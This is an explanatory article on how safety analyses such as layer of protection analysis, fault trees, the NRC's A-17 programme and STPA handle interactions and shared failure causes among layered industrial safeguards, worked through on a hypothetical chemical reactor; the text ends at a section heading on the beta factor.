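# How safety analyses account for interactions between layered safeguards

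## Safeguards, layers and the assumption that they fail independently

Layered protection is the practice of placing several safeguards between a hazard and the people it could harm, so that no single failure leads to an accident. A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a hazard from causing harm, and engineers call it a layer when its place in a sequence matters. Chemical plants, nuclear reactors and large buildings depend on safeguards in series, as do AI services that screen a model's inputs and outputs. To judge whether the layers are enough, analysts commonly estimate how often each one fails and multiply the estimates. This is correct only if the safeguards fail independently, meaning that the failure of one does not change the probability that another fails, and often they do not. A safeguard can also affect others when it works as intended. An interaction is any effect that one safeguard's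 action, inaction or failure has on whether or how another works.

### A reactor with three safeguards

Two liquids react in a vessel and give off heat while cooling water runs through a jacket around the wall. The guidance leaflet *Chemical reaction hazards and the risk of thermal runaway* explains that the heat produced grows with the volume of the mixture, whereas the heat removed depends on the surface area. A production vessel therefore has less cooling to spare than a laboratory flask. If the cooling water stops, the mixture warms and the reaction speeds up, giving off heat even faster. This thermal runaway can raise the pressure until the vessel bursts.

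Three safeguards protect the vessel. At a high temperature, an alarm sounds and an operator starts a standby cooling pump. At a higher temperature, an automatic trip (a sensor, a logic unit and valves) shuts off the feed of reactants and lets cold solvent into the vessel. If the pressure still climbs, a relief valve opens and discharges the contents to a catch tank.

The loss of cooling is the initiating event, the failure or error that starts a sequence towards harm. Suppose it happens 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years. Analysts take such frequencies from equipment records or calculate them from human error rates. Chambers (2020), in *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach*, analyses a fuel depot where staff open the valves to the wrong tank once in 200 transfers. At 50 transfers a year, this gives 0.25 initiating events a year.

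A demand is an occasion when a safeguard is needed, and the safeguard's probability of failure on demand (PFD) is the chance that it fails then. Suppose the reactor's alarm and operator together have a PFD of 0.1, and the trip and relief valve each have a PFD of 0.01. These are typical values. Chambers, of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, gives the depot's high-level alarm a PFD no better than 0.1. For relief valves, a screening table from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) lists 0.01, though the published figures beside it range from 0.1 to 0.00001.

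A PFD has to cover everything that could stop the safeguard from working. Plants often install isolation valves on either side of a relief valve so that fitters can remove it for maintenance. *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026) reports company studies in which the relief valves had PFDs between 0.001 and 0.02, while the chance that somebody had left an isolation valve shut was about 0.01 to 0.04. The committee behind an industry guidebook therefore set the PFD of the whole arrangement at 0.1 until a site could prove better control of its isolation valves or fit something more reliable. The reactor's 0.01 assumes that the site has done one or the other.

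Analysts use two kinds of diagram. An event tree works forward from the initiating event through the success or failure of each safeguard. For the reactor, it has four endings: the operator restores the cooling, the trip stops the reaction, the relief valve saves the vessel, or the vessel bursts. A fault tree works back from a failure to the combinations of causes that produce it, a method that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Fault tree handbook* classes as deductive. Starting from the burst vessel, the analyst asks what must have gone wrong for the trip to fail, identifies the sensor, the logic unit or a valve as possible causes, and then asks what could have made each of those fail. A cause that appears in two places on the tree suggests that two safeguards are not separate. The tree can still omit causes that the analyst did not think of. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace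 Applications* (2002) cautions that a tree includes only the faults that contribute to its top event and that the analyst considers realistic.

The results go into a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Operators of major-hazard sites in Britain make such an argument in a safety report. HSE's *Safety report assessment technical criteria* require the report to link the site's measures clearly to its major accident hazards and to show how those measures will prevent foreseeable failures.

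### Why analysts multiply

With the figures above, the frequency of a burst vessel is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.000001 a year, which is one accident in a million years. The calculation is simple, which explains much of its appeal. During the 1990s, chemical companies turned it into a formal method called layer of protection analysis (LOPA), which multiplies an initiating event's frequency by the PFDs of safeguards judged independent. The Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS) describes LOPA as a streamlined tool that relies on conservative rules and order-of-magnitude estimates. Bridges and Dowell, who were among its originators, think analysts have probably carried out several million of these studies. They also say that LOPA cannot be used if the layers are not independent, and that the analyst then needs an event tree or a fault tree.

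Suppose the relief valve fails in half the cases where the trip has failed, perhaps because the mixture forms a sticky polymer that coats the trip's temperature sensor and also plugs the valve's inlet. The valve's overall PFD can still be 0.01, and an inspector who looks only at the valve's record would see nothing odd. But the last factor in the calculation is now 0.5, so the frequency rises to 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.5, or 5 accidents in 100,000 years, which is fifty times the first answer.

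| What happens after the cooling fails | Per year, if the safeguards fail independently | Per year, if the valve fails in half of trip failures |
|---|---|---|
| Operator restores cooling | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Operator fails, trip stops the reaction | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |
| Operator and trip fail, relief valve saves the vessel | 0.000099 | 0.00005 |
| All three fail, vessel bursts | 0.000001 | 0.00005 |

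The general formula makes the difference explicit. Write f for the frequency of the initiating event E, and write A, T and R for the failure of the alarm and operator, of the trip and of the relief valve. The frequency with which all three fail after a loss of cooling is

f × P(A | E) × P(T | E, A) × P(R | E, A, T)

where the upright bar means "given that". The last term, for instance, is the probability that the relief valve fails given that the cooling, the operator and the trip have all failed already. This expression assumes nothing; it is the ordinary rule for the probability that several things all happen. If the safeguards are independent of the initiating event and of one another, each conditional probability equals the safeguard's plain PFD, and the formula shrinks to

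f × P(A) × P(T) × P(R)

So the simple product is a special case. At the other extreme, if the relief valve always failed when the trip did, the last term would be 1 and the frequency would be one accident in 10,000 years, the same as with no relief valve.

Most vessels have more than one initiating event, and the analyst must add up the results for all of them. Chambers typically finds three to five credible events in a study and warns that designing for only the worst one is likely to understate the protection a plant needs.

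### Safeguards that share a cause of failure

In the simplest case, the product is misleading because one cause disables two safeguards, as the polymer does. The initiating event can itself be such a cause. In Chambers's depot, staff use an automatic gauge to decide when to stop filling the tank, and the high-level alarm takes its reading from the same gauge. If the gauge sticks at a low reading, it causes the overfill and keeps the alarm from sounding. P(A | E) is then 1, not 0.1, so an analyst who enters 0.1 claims a tenfold reduction in risk that does not exist.

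People can also be the shared cause. Bridges and colleagues mention dependent errors in which someone miscalibrates several sensors. Safety engineers have methods for finding shared causes and calculating their effect, and they look for these causes more routinely than for any other departure from independence.

### Demands that are hard for every safeguard

Two safeguards with no part in common can still tend to fail on the same occasions, because some occasions are harder than others. Suppose that nine in ten cooling failures come late in a batch, when little reactant remains and the temperature rises slowly, while the rest come early and the temperature rises quickly. Suppose also that the trip and the relief valve each have a PFD of 0.001 on the slow runaways and 0.091 on the fast ones. Averaged over all demands, each has a PFD of 0.01, as before, and multiplying the averages gives a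 joint failure probability of 0.0001. The true figure is 0.9 × 0.001 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.091 × 0.091, or about 0.00083. That is roughly eight times higher, even though the two fail independently within each kind of runaway.

The reasoning comes from Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2004), in *The impact of 'difficulty' variation on the probability of coincident failure*, who applied it to a nuclear reactor protection system with two channels, either of which could shut the reactor down. If a share wᵢ of demands is of type i, and the channels fail on that type with probabilities xᵢ and yᵢ, then

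P(both fail) = Σ wᵢ xᵢ yᵢ

whereas the simple product is (Σ wᵢ xᵢ) × (Σ wᵢ yᵢ). The gap between the two is the covariance of x and y, a measure of how far the demands that are hard for one channel are also hard for the other. When it is positive, the product is too optimistic. If either channel copes equally well with every type of demand, the covariance is zero and the product is exact, however erratic the other channel may be. And if each channel is strong where the other is weak, the pair does better than independence.

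Analysts seldom know both sets of probabilities. In the nuclear case, the team could estimate the hardware's PFD for each of fewer than 20 demand types, but had only a single average for the software in one channel. Bishop and colleagues showed that analysts can still get a safe upper limit by assuming that the software's failures fall on the demand types where the other channel is weakest. In the chemical reactor example, if only the trip's average of 0.01 is known, this assumption puts all of the trip's failures among the fast runaways and gives a joint probability of at most 0.01 × 0.091, or 0.00091. The limit holds only if demands of the same type are alike.

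Safeguards built separately can still fail together. In *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, Littlewood and Strigini (2004) observe that early writers on software spoke of "independent" teams building "independent" versions in the hope that these would fail "independently", and that only the last use of the word has a formal definition. If two programs each fail once in a thousand demands, the pair will fail once in a million only if their failures are statistically independent. Littlewood and Strigini consider claims of such independence rarely, if ever, correct. In experiments, separately written programs failed together much more often than multiplying their individual failure rates would predict. The pairs were still a good deal more reliable on average than single programs, so a second safeguard was worth having.

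### A response that changes the situation for the next safeguard

The cases so far all involve a failure, but a safeguard can also defeat the next one by working as its designers intended. The reactor's trip lets cold solvent into the vessel, which raises the liquid level. Suppose the solvent slows the runaway without stopping it. Bubbles of gas and vapour form inside the liquid and lift its surface, an effect known as level swell. Duxbury and Wilday explain in *The Design of Reactor Relief Systems* that once the surface reaches the vent, liquid and gas flow out together, and this mixture usually needs a larger vent than gas alone. Crowl and Tipler, in *Sizing Pressure-Relief Devices*, say the vent area typically needs to be two to ten times as large. If the designer sized the relief valve for vapour, it opens at the right pressure and passes as much as a valve of its size can, but the vessel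 still bursts.

No component failed in this hypothetical example. The sensor read correctly, the solvent valve opened and the relief valve lifted, and each would have passed its own inspection. A careful designer might well avoid the problem, since Duxbury and Wilday advise assuming mixed flow for most runaway reactions. But the designer would also have to know that the trip adds liquid, and how much.

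Better conditional probabilities in the formula do not fully repair this, because the formula counts only the path on which all three safeguards fail. If the analyst scores the trip as a success whenever its valves move, the event tree marks the path to the accident as safe. In the table, the trip operates 0.0099 times a year, almost ten thousand times the calculated frequency of a burst. If one in a hundred of those operations ended with an overwhelmed relief valve, the vessel would burst about once in 10,000 years, a hundred times more often than the simple product gives. The trip can also make the relief valve's task easier, because shutting off the feed leaves less material to react.

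Definitions of an independent layer differ on whether they cover this kind of effect. CEP's *LOPA*, an overview in AIChE's magazine, requires a layer to be independent of the initiating event and of the components of other layers. The reactor meets this requirement because the trip and the relief valve share no components. CCPS also requires a layer to work independently of "the action of any other layer of protection", which is not true of the reactor. A reviewer will discover this only by asking what the solvent does to the relief valve.

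### Why safeguards are assessed one at a time

Part of the reason is organisational, because nobody has the job of examining how one team's safeguards affect another's. Operations staff look after alarms and drills, instrument engineers look after trips, and mechanical inspectors look after relief valves, each with their own standards and records. Bridges and colleagues complain that the standards for automatic trips include only the instruments in the calculation, and so leave out the error of switching a trip to bypass and forgetting to switch it back.

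Joint failures are also too rare to learn from directly. By the figures that assume independence, the reactor's relief valve would face a real demand once in 10,000 years, while a site may have 20 years of operating history. Near misses could fill some of the gap. Bridges and colleagues include any occasion when staff find a layer in a failed state, and would expect 20 to 100 near-miss reports for every actual loss, but the industry files about two.

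Testing the whole sequence would mean stopping the cooling on a live reaction, keeping the operator from intervening, and seeing whether the relief valve could handle whatever was left in the vessel after the trip. Few owners would pay for that or accept the danger. A fitter can test the valve cheaply on a workshop bench, so its record consists mostly of bench tests, with clean gas and no solvent.

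## Finding what safeguards share and how they affect each other

There is so little direct evidence of how safeguards behave together that an analyst has to look for connections between them in drawings and procedures, and by walking round the plant. The easiest place to start is with the rules on which safeguards an analyst may count in LOPA.

### Which safeguards LOPA may count

In LOPA, analysts include a factor for a safeguard in the multiplication only if it qualifies as an independent protection layer. According to *Qualifying Safeguards as IPLs for LOPA*, a note from the process-safety consultancy Primatech, the safeguard must be effective, meaning it prevents the harm when it works as designed, and the site must be able to audit it. It must also be independent of the initiating event, of the components of any safeguard the analyst has already credited, and of the conditions that made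 another safeguard fail.

The chemical reactor with its alarm, trip and relief valve can break each of these independence rules. Suppose a power cut stops the main cooling pump, and the standby pump runs off the same supply. The alarm sounds and the operator tries to start the standby pump, but no water flows. The analyst therefore cannot count the alarm and operator as a safeguard against a power cut, but can still count them when the main pump seizes. The rule also applies to people. In one of Primatech's examples, an operator's mistake causes the problem and the safeguard relies on the same operator to correct it.

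If an engineer adds a second trip, which injects a chemical to stop the reaction, and wires it to the first trip's temperature sensor, a sensor that reads too low will disable both, so only one of them counts as a safeguard. The sticky polymer that fouls both the trip and the relief valve breaks the remaining rule, and an analyst who compared only their parts lists would miss it.

Where two safeguards depend on each other, Primatech advises crediting only one, either the one with the higher PFD or the one that receives the first demand. If the alarm (PFD 0.1) and the trip (PFD 0.01) share a sensor, the analyst credits the alarm under either rule and uses a factor of 0.1 instead of 0.001. This undervalues the trip, which would still work if the operator failed to respond to the alarm. But the result is conservative, because the two safeguards cannot both fail more often than the alarm does.

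That reassurance covers only failures. CCPS's seven attributes of a protection layer include functionality, which Primatech describes as working in actual service conditions and within the time available, "even in the presence of other protection layer failures". An analyst who applied this strictly would catch the problem with the reactor's relief valve, because its actual service conditions include a mixture of liquid and gas. But an analyst guided by the phrase about failures will ask what happens when the trip fails, rather than when it works, which is when the valve's problem arises.

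### Asking what each safeguard does to every other

A more thorough search takes the safeguards in pairs. For each pair, the analyst asks whether anything safeguard A does changes B's inputs, power or timing, or the demand B has to meet. The analyst considers what happens if A acts when needed, fails to act, or acts when not needed, which engineers call false or spurious activation. Each pair is checked in both directions, because the trip may affect the relief valve without the relief valve affecting the trip. With n safeguards there are n × (n − 1) ordered pairs, so the reactor's three safeguards give six questions and six safeguards would give 30.

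The entries below are hypothetical, but a reviewer could check each of them on the reactor's drawings or with a calculation.

| Cause ↓ / affected → | Alarm and operator | Trip | Relief valve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm and operator | – | Acts: cold water chills the wall beside the trip's sensor, which reads low and delays the trip | False activation: needless cooling slows the reaction, unreacted feed builds up, and a later runaway is more violent |
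| Trip | Acts: solvent cools the mixture for a while, the alarm clears, and the operator leaves the standby pump off | – | Acts: solvent raises the level, so the valve has to pass liquid as well as gas. Fails: the feed continues and the valve has more to discharge |
| Relief valve | Acts: vapour from the catch tank keeps the operator away from the standby pump's switch | False activation: boiling at low pressure holds the temperature below the trip point, and the feed keeps running | – |

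Most of these entries describe equipment that is working properly. Some will turn out not to matter. For example, whether cold water can give the trip a false reading depends on where the sensor is, which a drawing will show. The analyst should also record the pairs with no effect and give a reason, because a reviewer can't tell from a blank cell whether anyone considered that pair.

The work grows quickly as safeguards are added. Each pair involves three kinds of behaviour and four things that could change, so six safeguards give 360 detailed questions. The matrix still omits cases where two safeguards together disrupt a third that neither would disrupt alone, and six safeguards allow 60 of those combinations. It also covers only what the analyst has listed. Electrical power, compressed air, drains and ventilation are not safeguards, but they connect safeguards and need their own rows. Experience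 in nuclear plants suggests that these rows may be the most important.

### The nuclear search for hidden interactions

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) spent eleven years on this problem. In 1974 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an expert panel that advises the agency, called for an examination of unidentified dependencies between systems, and in 1978 the agency opened a programme called A-17. In *Survey and Evaluation of System Interaction Events and Sources*, Murphy, Casada and colleagues (1985) explain that experts doubted the existing reviews because reviewers often examined a plant one system at a time, and because the chemical, mechanical, civil and electrical engineers who designed it had trouble communicating.

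The NRC had to define "systems interaction" narrowly, because almost any serious event in a nuclear plant involves systems affecting one another. Its *Resolution of Unresolved Safety Issue A-17* (1989), a letter to every plant owner, defines the term as a chain that starts with a single credible failure and spreads through inconspicuous or unanticipated dependencies. Systems further along the chain may fail, or they may simply act, or not act, in a way the designers had not considered.

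An interaction counts as adverse if it has any of five results. It may weaken parts of a safety system that the designers assumed were independent, or it may let ordinary equipment weaken a safety system. It may start an accident while also disabling equipment or information that the operators need to deal with it, or it may do the same with a lesser disturbance. Finally, operators may have to leave the control room to act but find their way blocked, for example by a fire door that has closed automatically.

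Murphy and his colleagues at Oak Ridge National Laboratory and a contractor screened more than 4,000 events from reactor records. They classified 235 as adverse interactions and sorted them by how the effect had spread.

| Coupling | How the effect spreads | Events |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Shared systems or components, or a pipe, cable or other physical connection | 135 |
| Spatial | A shared location, or a link between locations such as ventilation or drains | 96 |
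| Human-induced | A malfunction prompts an operator to do the wrong thing, or hinders the right one | 4 |

The four human-induced cases are probably an undercount, because the records contained little about severe accidents, when stress makes such errors more likely. Murphy and colleagues note that the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 involved such an error.

The team also grouped the events into 23 categories. The largest, with 34 events, covered normal and emergency power supplies that interfered with each other. At one plant, operators started an emergency diesel generator as a precaution during a storm, connected it alongside the outside supply, and then lost both to an overload. In ten events, a fire protection system had damaged safety equipment or could have, and in eight, the drains could carry floodwater to such equipment.

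The way these events were discovered shows the risk of relying on routine checks. Of the 235 events, 95 had occurred, and the other 140 were potential events, meaning weaknesses for which no initiating failure had yet happened. Operators discovered 79 of the 95 because something went wrong while the plant was running. Routine testing revealed nine, and a check of the design revealed one. By contrast, design checks or notices from equipment vendors revealed 97 of the 140 potential events. Part of this difference arises because an interaction that a reviewer finds and corrects never becomes an actual event. The total for potential events is also inflated because the team counted a generic design flaw once for each plant that had it.

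Some of the NRC's lessons affect how an analyst should fill in a matrix. Designers can usually choose a safe direction for an automatic action, such as shutting the reactor down when in doubt, but the NRC drew attention to actions for which no direction is always safe. After a pipe break, for example, emergency pumps first draw water from a tank and later switch to a sump where the spilled water collects. If the switch comes too late, the tank runs dry, and if it comes too early, the sump may hold too little water. Technicians often leave part of such a system in its activated state during a test because they assume this is harmless. That may be wrong for these systems, so the matrix needs a separate question about false activation.

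Safety analyses also need to cover partial failures. In boiling-water reactors, designers had assumed that the compressed air serving the emergency shutdown system would fail safe, by bleeding away completely. Nobody had analysed a partial loss of pressure. A fault in the air supply could in fact leave water in a space that has to be empty for the control rods to go in.

In 1989 the NRC decided not to ask every plant to search for all its adverse interactions. Utilities and national laboratories had tried full-scope searches, which took considerable time and money without giving confidence that they had found even most of the interactions. The agency instead asked owners to learn from operating experience, to consider internal flooding in studies they were already preparing, and to look for interactions in their probabilistic risk assessments, which estimate the chance of an accident from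 event trees and fault trees. The NRC closed the issue without imposing new requirements on plant owners, according to its *Item A-17*.

This judgement applied to searching an entire nuclear plant, with its thousands of components, and does not rule out smaller searches. According to the same letter, a properly focused search for certain spatial and functional interactions was expected to improve safety at existing plants. Filling in a matrix of six safeguards and their support systems is a search of that kind. The matrix's owner can say which questions were asked, but some interactions may remain undiscovered.

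### The advisory committee's objections

The advisory committee was dissatisfied because, as NRC staff summarise it, the agency had made issues manageable by limiting their scope, so some hazards were not covered by any of them. The staff had not coordinated related issues thoroughly and had made inconsistent assumptions about them. In 1986, while A-17 was still open, the agency set up the Multiple System Responses Program to collect these concerns from letters and meeting minutes and state them precisely enough to be assessed. The programme did not judge whether the concerns were valid.

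It produced a list of 21 issues. Several concerned safeguards that harm other safeguards, for example when a fire suppression system sprays safety equipment or an earthquake sets off many such systems at once. Others concerned support systems that weaken gradually, such as ventilation, electrical power and compressed air. The staff passed eleven issues to the examinations each owner was carrying out for its own plant and stopped treating the other ten as separate issues. They said existing work covered eight of those ten, and judged that one carried negligible risk and one was a matter of compliance with existing rules.

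The staff's reasons for dropping items were not equally strong. One dropped item was untimely operation, in which a false signal makes equipment act in an unplanned sequence. The staff reviewed past events and found that human error was the main cause and that many of the events had only shut down a reactor or turbine. They judged that the rest fell within existing issues or within what the plants were built to withstand. But a record of mostly mild events is weak evidence about rare, severe sequences.

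When the committee raised the issue of hidden dependencies between control systems and protection systems, the staff cited A-17's finding that systematic searches cost too much for what they achieve, and left the matter to the plant examinations. But a finding that searches are incomplete does not show that the remaining dependencies are unimportant.

The committee and the NRC staff disagreed openly about compressed air. An NRC office had recommended that every plant test what happens when air pressure falls slowly, but the agency did not adopt the recommendation. The committee said further work was needed to show that a gradual loss was safe at every plant. The staff countered that owners had already found and corrected dozens of air-system problems by other means, and that the test would be expensive and might itself endanger a plant. The agency closed the programme in 2002, after the plant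 examinations had ended.

### Searching for unsafe control

The matrix and the A-17 searches both start from a list of equipment, whereas System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from the accident and treats it as a control problem. STPA grew out of Nancy Leveson's work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and interest in it rose as software took over more plant decisions. A draft NRC document, *RIL 1101* (2014), notes that unwanted interactions are becoming significant contributors to hazards in digital systems.

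The analysis has four steps. The analyst first names the losses to prevent and the hazards, or dangerous states, that could lead to them. For the reactor, the loss is a burst vessel, and one hazard is that the mixture produces more gas and liquid than the vent can discharge.

In the second step, the analyst draws the control structure, a diagram in which downward arrows show commands, such as "admit solvent", and upward arrows show feedback, such as a temperature reading. A controller may be a machine or a person, and both rely on a process model, which is the controller's representation of the plant's state. A machine's process model is in its software, while an operator's comes from training, procedures and experience.

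The third step is to examine every command for ways it could be unsafe. *Application of STPA in Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Koivisto, 2025) lists four, which the table applies to the solvent command.

| How a command can be unsafe | The reactor's "admit solvent" command |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give it | A runaway begins and the trip adds no solvent |
| The controller gives it when it causes a hazard | The trip adds solvent to a vessel that is nearly full, and the swelling liquid reaches the vent |
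| It comes too early, too late or out of order | The solvent valve opens before the feed valve closes, and the vessel takes in both |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | Solvent keeps flowing after the vessel has had enough |

In the fourth step, the analyst looks for the reasons the trip would add solvent to a vessel that is nearly full. In this design, the trip's logic reads the temperature but has no information about the liquid level, so it opens the valve exactly as the specification requires. The analyst finds this cause, which involves no component failure, by asking what information the controller receives. John Thomas, a researcher in Leveson's group, counts flawed requirements like this one among the causes that fault trees leave out (*Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*).

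The analyst also has to ask why a correct command might have no effect. The solvent valve could open when commanded, but no solvent would flow in if the pressure in the vessel had already risen above the pressure in the solvent tank. Again, a delay could cause this without any part being broken.

### Trying several methods on real events

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for power companies, compared six hazard analysis methods on two events from reactor cooling systems. *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems* (2013), an NRC transcript, records the EPRI team's discussion of the work with a subcommittee of the advisory committee.

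In one event, a system that pumps water into a reactor at high pressure turned itself off when operators pressed the start button during a test. A steam turbine drives the pump, and three valves in a row control the steam. The inlet valve was shut but leaking, so the turbine was already spinning at about 700 revolutions a minute. The digital controller could return its own valve to the closed starting position only after the turbine slowed below a set speed, so that valve was wide open. The control room displayed the water flow but not the turbine's speed, and the operators did not know that the controller had not reset.

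Bruce Geddes of the EPRI team told the subcommittee that everything had worked as designed, and that neither a fault tree nor a design failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) would have revealed the problem. An FMEA lists the ways each component can fail and traces the effects. EPRI gave a block diagram of the system to Thomas and another MIT researcher, who returned three days later with a list of ways it could misbehave, including the actual cause. *Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis*, a presentation on STPA, describes the exercise as a blind study.

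The result is impressive, but it concerns a single event, and the analysts were experts from the group that developed the method. A long list of causes may also include the right one among many that do not matter. "Everything worked" is slightly overstated too, since a steam valve leaked. A fault tree could include both a leaking valve and a controller that had not reset, if an analyst thought to combine them. STPA makes that more likely because analysts using it examine what a controller might wrongly assume about the plant.

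A different method did well in the other event, which involved a control system for cooling-water pumps with two communication modules in one cabinet. One module failed, and while technicians were replacing it they dropped a screw, which shorted the circuit board behind both modules and disabled the other. Two pumps stopped supplying water and the plant shut down. EPRI's fault tree had identified the loss of both modules as serious, but its FMEA, by engineers with some 30 years' experience, had not included a failure of the shared board. The team found that this one failure could disable both modules by using a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which a facilitator leads a group through guide words such as "no" or "more" for each element of a design.

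John Stetkar, a member of the subcommittee, warned against reusing existing fault trees as though they were complete. In his experience, analysts leave out events they expect to be unimportant, such as a normally open valve closing on a false signal, and they are sometimes wrong. Geddes thought a reasonable effort on each of two methods would probably take less work than pushing either to its limit. Using two methods makes sense for interactions between safeguards, because analysts need to ask different questions to find a shared circuit board than to find a controller acting on wrong information.

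### Long lists without probabilities

According to the *STPA Primer*, STPA finds all the causes that other techniques find, and more. Koivisto tested this claim on a small scale at the Loviisa nuclear plant in Finland, using a backup system that adds water to the spent fuel pool if normal cooling fails and the pool begins to boil. The loss to prevent was melting fuel, and one hazard was the water boiling down to the top of the fuel.

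For one command in the analysis, a field operator opens valves by hand to connect a water source. An operator who follows the wrong procedure could connect the pump to an empty tank. In another scenario, the operator makes the right connection, but the pipe contains air. Conditions during a severe accident prevent anyone from reaching the valve that would release the air, and the pump breaks.

STPA found all 40 failure modes listed in the plant's existing FMEA. It also produced scenarios similar to the four operator errors in the plant's risk model, with more detail about how each could arise. Koivisto still concluded that the method offered little benefit for the extra time it took. Nuclear experts valued the control diagram most because it combined many documents in one picture that people from different disciplines could discuss. Hazardous interactions were often visible directly in the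 diagram.

The study left out every other means of cooling the pool, so it provides little evidence about interactions between safeguards. The backup system also has no automatic control, so there was no software that could act on an incorrect model of the plant. The comparison with FMEA covered only a single, simple safeguard, which is where FMEA works best.

A practical weakness of STPA in this study is that it produced many scenarios even for a simple system and treats them all as equally important. A designer who can still change the drawings can tolerate this, but the owner of a finished plant cannot afford to fix everything and needs to know which scenarios are likely. LOPA also cannot use a scenario without a numerical likelihood.

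Engineers have tried to supply the missing ranking. Koivisto mentions a study of another Finnish plant, Olkiluoto, whose analysts gave the scenarios risk priority numbers, and regards this as a crude solution. NEI 20-07, a guidance document from the Nuclear Energy Institute, a US industry body, instead uses the plant's probabilistic risk assessment to set a target for how much risk reduction is necessary. Engineers then use STPA to find the scenarios, score how well the proposed measures would eliminate or limit each one, and compare the scores with a benchmark that matches the target. How rigorous the work has to be therefore depends on probabilities, but engineers still don't assign a probability to each scenario.

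An analyst can sometimes also use a finding to revise the event tree. In the reactor's tree, the branch on which the trip acts would split in two, depending on whether the vessel has room for the solvent. The flaw in the trip's logic has no failure rate, because the trip will add solvent to a full vessel every time. The analyst instead needs to know how often the vessel is that full when the trip acts, and may be able to find this in the site's batch records.

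## Calculating joint failure when safeguards share causes

Analysts can put some of the findings from such a search directly into a calculation. A part that two safeguards share is the easiest to include, because the analyst can usually estimate how often it fails and see how its failure affects each safeguard. Because of the shared part, multiplying the safeguards' separate PFDs underestimates the probability that both fail, while the usual LOPA rule of crediting only one of them overestimates it. To get a figure between these two estimates, the analyst joins the event tree to the safeguards' fault trees.

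### One transmitter in two fault trees

Suppose the reactor's alarm and trip both rely on one temperature transmitter, which measures the temperature and sends out the reading. The transmitter has a PFD of 0.01. The rest of the trip (its logic unit and valves) fails with probability 0.02. The rest of the alarm, including the operator and the standby pump, fails with probability 0.1.

Each safeguard fails if the transmitter or the rest of the safeguard fails. The trip's PFD is therefore 1 − (0.99 × 0.98), or 0.0298, and the alarm's is 1 − (0.99 × 0.9), or 0.109. Multiplying the two gives about 0.0032, which is incorrect because the safeguards share one transmitter. Multiplying would be correct if each had its own transmitter and the two transmitters failed independently.

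In a linked model, each safeguard in the event tree has its own fault tree, with the safeguard's failure at the top. For the path on which the alarm and the trip both fail, the software combines their fault trees with an AND gate, which represents a failure that occurs only if all its inputs occur. It then traces the combined tree down to basic events, the individual failures at the bottom. The transmitter's failure must have the same name in both trees for the software to treat it as one event. If two teams gave it different names, the software would count two transmitters and give no warning.

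Write X for the failure of the transmitter, V for the failure of the rest of the trip, and H for the failure of the rest of the alarm. Both safeguards fail when

(X or V) and (X or H)

which multiplies out to

(X and X) or (X and H) or (V and X) or (V and H)

Boolean algebra, the arithmetic of true and false statements, shortens this. "X and X" means the same as X, because there is only one transmitter to fail. And since X is enough by itself, the combinations "X and H" and "V and X" add nothing. What remains is

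X or (V and H)

The minimal cut sets are therefore the transmitter alone, and the rest of the trip together with the rest of the alarm. The probability that both safeguards fail is 0.01 + (0.02 × 0.1) − (0.01 × 0.02 × 0.1), or about 0.0120. Subtracting the last term avoids double-counting cases in which both cut sets occur. The result is nearly four times the product of the two safeguards' failure probabilities. That product is too low mainly because it treats the shared transmitter's failure as two independent events, with a joint probability of 0.01 × 0.01 instead of 0.01.

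The table gives the frequency of a burst vessel under each of the three treatments. The calculations use the same values as before, with cooling failing 0.1 times a year and an independent relief valve with a PFD of 0.01.

| Treatment of the shared transmitter | Alarm and trip both fail | Vessel bursts, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply the separate PFDs | 0.0032 | 0.0000032 |
| Link the fault trees | 0.0120 | 0.000012 |
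| Credit only the alarm | 0.109 | 0.000109 |

The trip is worth having because it cuts the accident frequency to about a ninth of what it would be with the alarm alone. An analyst who credited only the alarm might tell the owner to buy another safeguard the plant does not need.

### Models with thousands of cut sets

Software can find minimal cut sets in much larger trees. *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis* (Jahanian, 2025) works through an algorithm called MOCUS. The algorithm starts at the top of the tree and replaces each gate with its inputs. It writes the inputs of an AND gate in one row and gives each input of an OR gate its own row. When only basic events remain, every row is a cut set, and the algorithm removes the redundant ones.

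Jahanian's example is an automatic shutdown system with three sensors, a logic unit, a relay and two valves. It has seven minimal cut sets, and its probability of being unavailable is about 0.000045. The failure of both valves accounts for 95 per cent of that probability, so better sensors would hardly reduce it.

An exact calculation has to subtract the overlap between every pair of cut sets, add back the overlap between every three, and so on. This soon becomes impractical, so programs usually calculate an upper limit. The simplest is the sum of the cut sets' probabilities, which in the transmitter example is 0.012 instead of the exact 0.01198. The error is small when failures are rare.

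Ranking the cut sets can reveal a shared cause that analysts would miss by studying one safeguard at a time. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment Procedures Guide for Offshore Applications* (Cross and Youngblood, 2018), a draft guide from NASA and Idaho National Laboratory, models a well kick, in which oil or gas pushes into a well during drilling. The linked model has 10,551 cut sets. The guide prints five as a sample, and all five include the driller failing to notice the kick or to act in time.

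The analyst still has to check that the combinations make sense. Cross and Youngblood give the example of two standby generators that each spend some time out of service for maintenance. The software will produce a cut set in which both are out of service at once, even if the site never allows this, and the analyst must delete it. Support systems can also form loops. On a drill ship, seawater cools the fresh water that cools the diesel generators, and the generators power the seawater pumps. Software generally cannot produce cut sets from such a loop, so the analyst has to decide where to break it.

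Test dates can correlate the failures of two parts that have nothing else in common. In Jahanian's example, each valve's probability of being in a failed state rises from near zero after its annual test to about 0.013 before the next one, with an average of about 0.0066. If technicians test both valves on the same day, both are least reliable at the same time, and the average probability that both have failed is about a third higher than the product of their individual averages. If technicians test them six months apart, it is about a sixth lower than that product. The arithmetic is the same as for demands that are hard for every safeguard, with time since the last test in place of difficulty.

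### The beta factor

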